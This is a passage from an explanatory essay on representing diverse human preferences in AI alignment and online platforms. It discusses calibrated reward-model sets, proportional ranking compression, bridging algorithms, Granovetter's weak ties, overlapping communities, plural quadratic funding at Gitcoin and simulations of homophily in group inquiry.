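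A small set of reward functions can be fairly accurate. If developers could pick k people at random and use their true reward functions, the average squared error would be at most 1/(4k), whatever the size of the population. For 25 people that limit is 0.01, or a typical error of about 10 percentage points. But developers can't observe anyone's true reward function, and finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues therefore build the set one model at a time. They train the first reward model on the observed vote shares and each later one on the errors that remain, readjusting the weights each time.

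They tested this on four datasets, three with human judgments and one with simulated ones. On new questions, two to four reward models matched the vote shares better than any single model that always picks one answer in each pair. Such a model is easy to beat, because a single ordinary Bradley–Terry model can already predict a 60:40 split. The more useful finding is that the reward models in each set ranked answers differently, so they could be used to train chatbots with distinct views. The researchers did not train those chatbots or ask people to use them.

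How developers use such a set matters as much as how well it fits. If each user in the example gets the answer that suits their group, the average score is 9.0, compared with 7.6 if everyone gets P. If the chatbot instead picks P, S or Q at random with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, the average falls to 7.3. The expected score for people in the smallest group is then 3.0, lower than the 4 they would get if everyone received P. The benefit comes from matching people to answers. A chatbot could do this by showing all three answers and letting users choose, or by guessing from what it knows about them, but guessing brings back the similarity assumption.

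Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, ask what any small set of views can promise. They assume that everyone has ranked all the answers, and look for a shorter list of rankings that represents them fairly. They define three kinds of fairness:

- **Positional proportionality** preserves how often each answer appears near the top.
- **Pairwise proportionality** preserves the share of people who prefer one answer to another.
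- **Proportionality for solid coalitions** gives people who agree on their top answers a fair share of the list.

They prove that developers can always achieve the first or the third efficiently. The guarantees are rounded down, which disadvantages small groups. If five rankings represent ten people, a group needs two people for each ranking it is guaranteed. In the example, the 60% group is guaranteed three rankings with P first, the 30% group is guaranteed one with S first, and the 10% group is guaranteed none.

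A list can also be proportional in one of these ways while containing views that nobody holds. Suppose two people rank three answers P > S > Q, one ranks them S > Q > P, and one ranks them Q > P > S. A list of the two rankings P > Q > S and Q > S > P satisfies positional proportionality, although none of the four people gave either ranking.

Pairwise proportionality is sometimes impossible, but it is always possible if the answers fit on a line and each person likes an answer less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. This line resembles the single axis in Community Notes. The three groups in the example don't fit this pattern, because the middle answer on such a line can't be anyone's last choice, and each of P, S and Q is some group's last choice.

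None of these definitions specifies which views a chatbot ought to represent. A perfectly calibrated set of reward models also gives weight to false beliefs, in proportion to how many people hold them. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues prove that developers can remove extreme reward models while keeping some of the calibration, but they count a model as extreme only if it disagrees with people more than twice as often as the best single model does. In one of their datasets, where the majority option wins 63% of the votes on average, an extreme model would have to disagree with people at least 74% of the time.

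The test also measures how unusual a view is, not whether it is harmful, so it could remove a reasonable minority view and keep a popular prejudice. The researchers suggest that on highly contested subjects, a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than a proportional one. Developers would then have to decide which subjects are highly contested and what counts as neutral.

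## What network sociology says about these alternatives

How well bridging or a minimum guarantee protects people depends on how developers divide them into groups. Developers often infer these groups from ratings, whereas sociologists who study networks start with whom people know and what they belong to. Their work helps explain what we can infer from agreement between groups, and why a group may need some distance from everyone else.

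### Bridges as ties between people

Sociologists used the word "bridge" long before bridging algorithms existed. In *The Strength of Weak Ties*, Granovetter (1973) used it for a tie that provides the only path between two people in a network. He argued that bridges are almost always weak ties, between people who spend little time together, rarely confide in each other and exchange few favours. A tie between close friends is rarely a bridge because they usually have another friend in common (triadic closure), who provides a second path between them.

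Suppose Ana works in an office of five people and Dora belongs to a group of five carers. Everyone knows everyone else in their own group, but the only tie between the groups is that Ana and Dora are acquaintances. Each group has ten ties inside it, and losing any one of them would cut nobody off. Without the tie between Ana and Dora, nothing could pass between the groups. If the carers hear about a new allowance, Ana's colleagues can learn about it from them only through her.

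The same tie is poor evidence of what the groups think. Suppose Ana and Dora both approve a statement about family duty and the other eight people reject it. Support is 20% in each group, but if only Ana and Dora rate the statement, the ratings show unanimous support on both sides. If one rater were drawn at random from each group, both would approve only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Two people who know each other across a divide may also be atypical of their groups or have influenced each other.

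Granovetter's evidence came from professionals and managers in a Boston suburb who had recently changed jobs. Of 54 who found the job through a contact, 17% saw that contact at least twice a week, 56% less often but more than once a year, and 28% once a year or less. He had no figures on how many acquaintances people have, so he could not rule out that weak ties supplied more jobs simply because there are more of them.

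He also reanalysed an experiment in which white Americans tried to get a booklet to a Black stranger by passing it along a chain of people they knew. 50% of the chains reached the stranger when the first white sender to pass the booklet to a Black person chose an acquaintance, compared with 26% when that sender chose a friend. The paper contains only a handful of such statistics and is otherwise almost entirely qualitative, as Watts points out in *Weak Ties and the Origins of Network Science*.

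The sociologist Ronald Burt's 1992 book *Structural Holes* focuses on the gaps that such ties span. A **structural hole** is a gap between groups with few or no ties to each other. Someone who spans one, as Ana and Dora do, hears things early and can influence what each group learns about the other. Such a broker can gain from keeping the groups apart, so a tie between groups doesn't guarantee that they will understand each other.

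Social scientists often call ties within a group **bonding ties** and ties between groups **bridging ties**. Bonding ties help members support each other and act together, while bridging ties bring in information that the group lacks.

### What approval across an axis can show

A bridging algorithm can reward agreement between people who have never been in contact. Its polarity axis may still reflect some social distance, since Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that it largely matches divisions in X's follower network. But following is one-way and requires no acquaintance, and the formula doesn't use data on who follows whom.

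Approval from both sides can therefore mean different things. Suppose a note says that a video of a flood comes from another country. People on both sides find it helpful, and would have done so without any divide between them. Suppose another note says that a claim popular on the left is false, and people on the left approve it. Their approval is better evidence that they are willing to accept an unwelcome correction, and perhaps that they trust the people or sources behind it.

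Both notes could have the same high note term and the same position near the middle of the axis, so the score can't distinguish them, but their subjects give a rough indication of the difference. X publishes notes on scams about four times as often as notes on immigration, so cross-party approval of an immigration note is probably more informative about relations between the parties.

Even that approval would not be trust in Granovetter's sense. He proposed that people trust a leader largely when somebody they know can vouch for the leader and, if necessary, intercede with the leader on their behalf. He used this to explain why the Italian community of Boston's West End failed to organise against the redevelopment that destroyed it, although its social life seemed cohesive. A neighbourhood can consist of close circles of friends with so few ties between them that no leader is trusted by all.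 Granovetter had not measured the West End's network, so this was a hypothesis. If it is right, two groups could approve hundreds of the same notes and still have nobody who could vouch for one group to the other.

A note's rating alone doesn't measure understanding or trust. To test whether bridging improves understanding, researchers could ask raters to predict how the other side will judge a note, then check whether their predictions improve as they see more published notes. To study trust, researchers could show the same note with and without the writer's political position.

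### Overlapping communities

In the example of Ana and Dora, each person belongs to one group. The German sociologist Georg Simmel thought this described villages better than cities. *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel*, an English account of his work, describes how medieval people's ties depended on their village and lord, neither of which they had chosen. Later, free associations let people choose some of their ties. Someone might now work with one set of people, worship with another and play music with a third.

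Simmel compared a person's groups to a system of coordinates, in which each new group locates the person more precisely. Many people are nurses and many are Catholics, but fewer are both, and fewer still also belong to a particular choir. According to *The Social Theory of Georg Simmel*, belonging to several groups lets people express more of their personality, but they lose the certainty that comes with belonging to only one.

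A single polarity axis leaves out most of a person's group memberships. A Catholic nurse might side with other nurses on pay and with other Catholics on abortion, so her allies would change with the subject. Andreou and Sirivianos found that a second axis improves predictions, which is consistent with Simmel's picture, although most people belong to far more than two groups.

*Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a social network built on overlapping communities. The platform would identify communities from stated memberships or from clusters of people with similar attitudes, so it would still partly rely on the similarity assumption. In each community, it would promote bridging content, which the community's main subgroups agree on, and balancing content, which represents one side of a dispute and comes with links to the other sides.

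Posts would carry labels such as "Popular with Americans" or "Americans are debating this". These are meant to create **common knowledge**, which exists when people agree, know that they agree, know that the others know it, and so on. Weyl and colleagues give the example of people from different countries who all speak English but can't use it to talk to each other until they find out that the others speak it too. Similarly, two political camps might agree about something for years without either realising it.

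A post's score in a community would be

$$\text{interest} \times \max(\text{bridging}, \text{balancing})$$

The platform would multiply each community's score by how devoted the user is to that community and by a weight for the community. It would add these results to a similar score for the user as an individual and allocate the user's attention in proportion.

Suppose Dora belongs to a hospital staff group and a church, and sees a post about paid leave for carers. Hospital staff are interested in the post (0.8) and mostly agree with it (0.9), so its score for that group is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Church members are less interested (0.5) and divided, with a balancing strength of 0.6, so its score for the church is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. If Dora's devotion is 0.7 to the hospital group and 0.3 to the church, and the communities have equal weights, the post's total is 0.7 × 0.72 + 0.3 × 0.30, or about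 0.59, before adding her individual score. The post would carry different labels for the two communities.

This design could show contested material that Community Notes would hold back. But a strongly divisive post can score as highly as a strongly unifying one, so the feed might still contain a lot of argument. Weyl and colleagues acknowledge that attention given to bridging content leaves less for balancing content.

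Minorities would have a guaranteed place only in some parts of the system. The platform would look at two to seven main subgroups in each community, so a small group might not count as a side in a national debate, although it could have a community of its own. Communities would also gain weight by paying for it or accepting advertising, which favours those with money or an audience that advertisers want. Weyl and colleagues suggest supporting new or poor communities, but they don't specify how much support would be enough.

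Overlap also makes the data problem worse. Weyl and colleagues count every non-empty overlap between communities as a community. Ten communities can produce up to 1,023 such combinations, including the original ten, and many would have too few members to reveal what they agree on.

They call the design speculative and untested. They also warn that strong communities can be harmful, citing research that found the Nazi party tended to consolidate power fastest in the parts of Weimar Germany with the most social capital.

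### Discounting agreement among people who share groups

Plural funding and voting rules give less weight to agreement among people in the same groups, because friends who have persuaded each other are not independent supporters.

These rules modify **quadratic funding**, which adds a subsidy to people's donations and favours projects with many donors. If c is each person's donation, the project receives

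$$\left(\sum_i \sqrt{c_i}\right)^2$$

Under quadratic funding, one person who gives $4 attracts no subsidy, while four people who give $1 each attract $12, for a total of $16. In theory, this funds a public good at the best level if donors are selfish and act independently. *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding* (Miller, Weyl and Erichsen, 2023) argues that even ordinary friendship breaks this result, because the formula doesn't distinguish friends who help each other from people who plan to cheat. The paper suggests that social media companies should similarly ask "popular with whom?" before promoting a post.

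Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025), in *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, describe a version developed for Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software and other public goods. Its subsidy depends on pairs of groups instead of pairs of people:

$$\sum_{g}\sum_{h} \sqrt{\left(\sum_{i \in g \setminus h} c_i w_{ig}\right)\left(\sum_{j \in h \setminus g} c_j w_{jh}\right)}$$

Here g and h are groups, and w is the strength of a person's membership in a group. Each person's memberships add up to 1. The expression g∖h means the people who are in g but not in h. For each pair of groups, the formula ignores anyone who belongs to both and pays nothing unless the project has donors on each side. These are the results for four people who give $1 each:

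| Donors | Ordinary subsidy | Plural subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| All four in one group | $12 | $0 |
| Three in one group, one in another | $12 | $3.46 |
| Two in each group | $12 | $4 |
| Two in each group, but one also belongs equally to the other group | $12 | $2.83 |

Gitcoin scales all the subsidies to fit a fixed pool, so the comparison between projects matters more than the dollar amounts. The last row resembles the problem with Ana and Dora. A person who belongs to both groups is useful for carrying news between them, but the formula doesn't count that person's support as evidence that the two groups agree.

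The voting version works similarly. Under ordinary quadratic voting, people spend credits on an issue, and each person's votes are the square root of the credits they spend, so four people who spend one credit each cast four votes. The plural version adds the plural subsidy to the total credits spent and takes the square root of the sum. The four people then have 2 votes if they all come from one group and about 2.8 if two come from each of two groups. A hundred people from a single group who spend one credit each would have 10 votes instead of 100.

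Finding the groups is the difficult part. Gitcoin looked for public records of events and organisations that donors had joined, but only about 20% of donors had any. It now treats everyone who gave to the same project as a group and sets the strength of each membership by the share of the donor's money that went to that project. Two strangers who independently support the same projects count as connected, so the method is closer to another similarity assumption than to a measure of social ties. One of the people who run Gitcoin's funding rounds complained that it penalises donors who reach the same conclusion separately.

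An earlier version also discounted donations when members of two groups shared a third group. Donors' groups overlapped so much that the discount often applied to everyone, and the money ended up spread almost evenly. This is a practical difficulty with Simmel's picture, because in a society of overlapping groups hardly anyone is completely independent of anyone else.

Since late 2023, organisers have used the plural rule, alone or blended with the ordinary one, in 32 of 38 Gitcoin rounds, which distributed about $4 million. Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who help run rounds. All eight thought the rule distributed money better, but half worried that it gave people less reason to take part. One of the researchers worked part-time for Gitcoin during some of the project. The interviews and adoption figures show that organisers like the rule, but not that the money went to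 more useful projects.

Miller and colleagues also simulated 25 people in five groups who cared to some extent about each other's welfare. The plural rule produced better results than ordinary quadratic funding even when people cared equally about everyone. Some of the benefit may therefore come from paying smaller subsidies rather than from identifying the right groups, since the ordinary rule overspends when people care about each other. Summer of Protocols' *Plurality in Practice* notes that plural rules have had little experimental testing.

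Miller, Kanich and Weyl (2024), in *A Case Study in Plural Governance Design*, suggest using the rule for public decisions in general, including decisions about AI alignment. A developer could use it to avoid counting a hundred annotators from one profession in one city as a hundred independent opinions. But the rule would give no subsidy to something that only one group wants, such as translating software into a small community's language, even if that group wants it badly and nobody else objects.

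### When like-minded clusters help

The alternatives so far treat agreement within a group as something to discount or overcome. But homophily can help people find things out. Fazelpour and Rubin's *Diversity and homophily in group inquiry* uses simulations to study when it does.

Their simulated people belonged to two identity groups and had to discover which of two options worked better. One succeeded 50% of the time and the other 49.9%. In each round, everyone tried the option they thought was better, shared the results with their contacts and updated their beliefs. The researchers compared networks in which everyone was connected to everyone else, sparser networks with random ties, and equally sparse networks in which ties within a group were up to eight times as likely as ties between groups.

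In the long run, sparse networks did better than networks in which everyone shared everything. When everybody hears about an unlucky run of results at once, they may all abandon the better option before anyone has tested it properly. Clustering by identity didn't noticeably change how often people eventually settled on the better option, but it helped them do so sooner. This makes the case for sparse ties stronger than the case for like-minded clusters.

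Trusting only like-minded people could be harmful. In one version, people gave more weight to evidence from contacts who had made the same choices. In random networks of ten people, 32% of runs ended in lasting disagreement, compared with 4% when people gave more weight to their own identity group. With so few contacts, people could quickly end up hearing only evidence that supported what they already believed.

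The results changed when people also felt pressure to act like others in their group. Fazelpour and Rubin added a small bonus for choosing what one's own group chose. At a strength of 0.004, someone who knew the true success rates would still pick the worse option if its lead among their contacts from their own group amounted to more than about a quarter of all their contacts. The table gives the share of runs in which all 40 people ended up choosing the better option:

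| Whose evidence people trust | Random ties | Ties twice as likely within groups | Ties eight times as likely within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's equally | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Mostly that of people who make the same choices | 94% | 85% | 63% |
| Mostly that of their own identity group | 84% | 62% | 45% |

In the most clustered networks, nearly nine in ten of a person's contacts came from their own group, so there were few outsiders to weaken the pressure. The groups often settled on different options. Trusting like-minded people now helped slightly, probably because it let people learn from outsiders who shared their doubts.

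These simulations apply more directly to fact-checking than to values, because one of the options in them was better. If two groups settle on different ways to care for elderly parents, neither is necessarily mistaken. The simulations also involve conformity to one's own group, whereas X's contributor scores might encourage conformity to the expected verdict.

### Why minorities may need spaces of their own

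Another argument for clusters applies even when there is no correct answer to find. In a 1990 essay, the philosopher Nancy Fraser argued that subordinated groups need places to talk among themselves, which she called "subaltern counterpublics", to work out what they want and find words for it. Her example was the feminist movement in the United States, whose journals, bookshops and meetings helped spread terms such as "sexual harassment". Before women had a term for it, a survey or a vote could easily have missed sexual harassment.

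The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made a similar case for what he calls enclaves, where people can develop views they might not express in mixed company. He also warns that like-minded people who talk only to each other often become more extreme. Fazelpour and Rubin's results suggest that pressure to conform inside an enclave can also silence its dissenters.

An enclave also needs ties to the outside. Granovetter argued that a new and unpopular idea will probably die out if the people who hold it have few weak ties, because it never leaves their circle. A minority may therefore need bonding ties while it works out a view and bridging ties to make that view known.

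Applying a bridging algorithm to everything would make the early stage harder. A view most people have never heard of is unlikely to win approval from both sides, so the algorithm would seldom show it, and few outsiders would have a chance to be persuaded. Developers could limit bridging to content that everyone sees and let smaller communities rank their own discussions. When collecting preferences for a language model, they could also ask members of a minority to discuss a question and write answers together before anyone rates them. This would help with the problem Zhang and colleagues found, that annotators can't choose a value that none of the answers expresses. These suggestions follow from the sociology, but they would need testing on real systems.

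### Matching the rule to the society

The network ideas point to different rules for different social structures, with uneven evidence:

| Social structure | Rule that seems to fit | What researchers have measured | What is still inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two large camps with few ties between them | Bridging, for content that everyone sees | Published notes reduce reposts about equally among left- and right-leaning users | That approval from both camps reflects trust or creates it |
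| Many overlapping groups and no single main divide | Bridging and balancing within each community | A second axis improves predictions of people's ratings | That ranking by community would work or would reduce division |
| Close-knit groups that can organise their members | Plural funding or voting | Most Gitcoin rounds used the plural rule, and the organisers interviewed preferred its results | That it funds more useful projects or improves decisions about AI |
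| A small minority outside the main divide | A space of its own, with a minimum guarantee in shared decisions | Maximin training produced small gains for simulated minorities | That the combination would help real minorities to form and spread their views |

A minimum guarantee suits a small minority better than the other rules do because it doesn't require anyone else's approval. A proportional share protects it less, since rounding can leave a small group with nothing.

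Most large populations contain several of these structures at once. An American political dispute may divide X's users into two camps, while Greek speakers on X have too few raters to judge their own notes. X could use bridging for the dispute, but Greek speakers first need to find each other. Collaborative filtering may help them do that better than any rule in the table, because it can connect people with unusual interests who have no friends in common.
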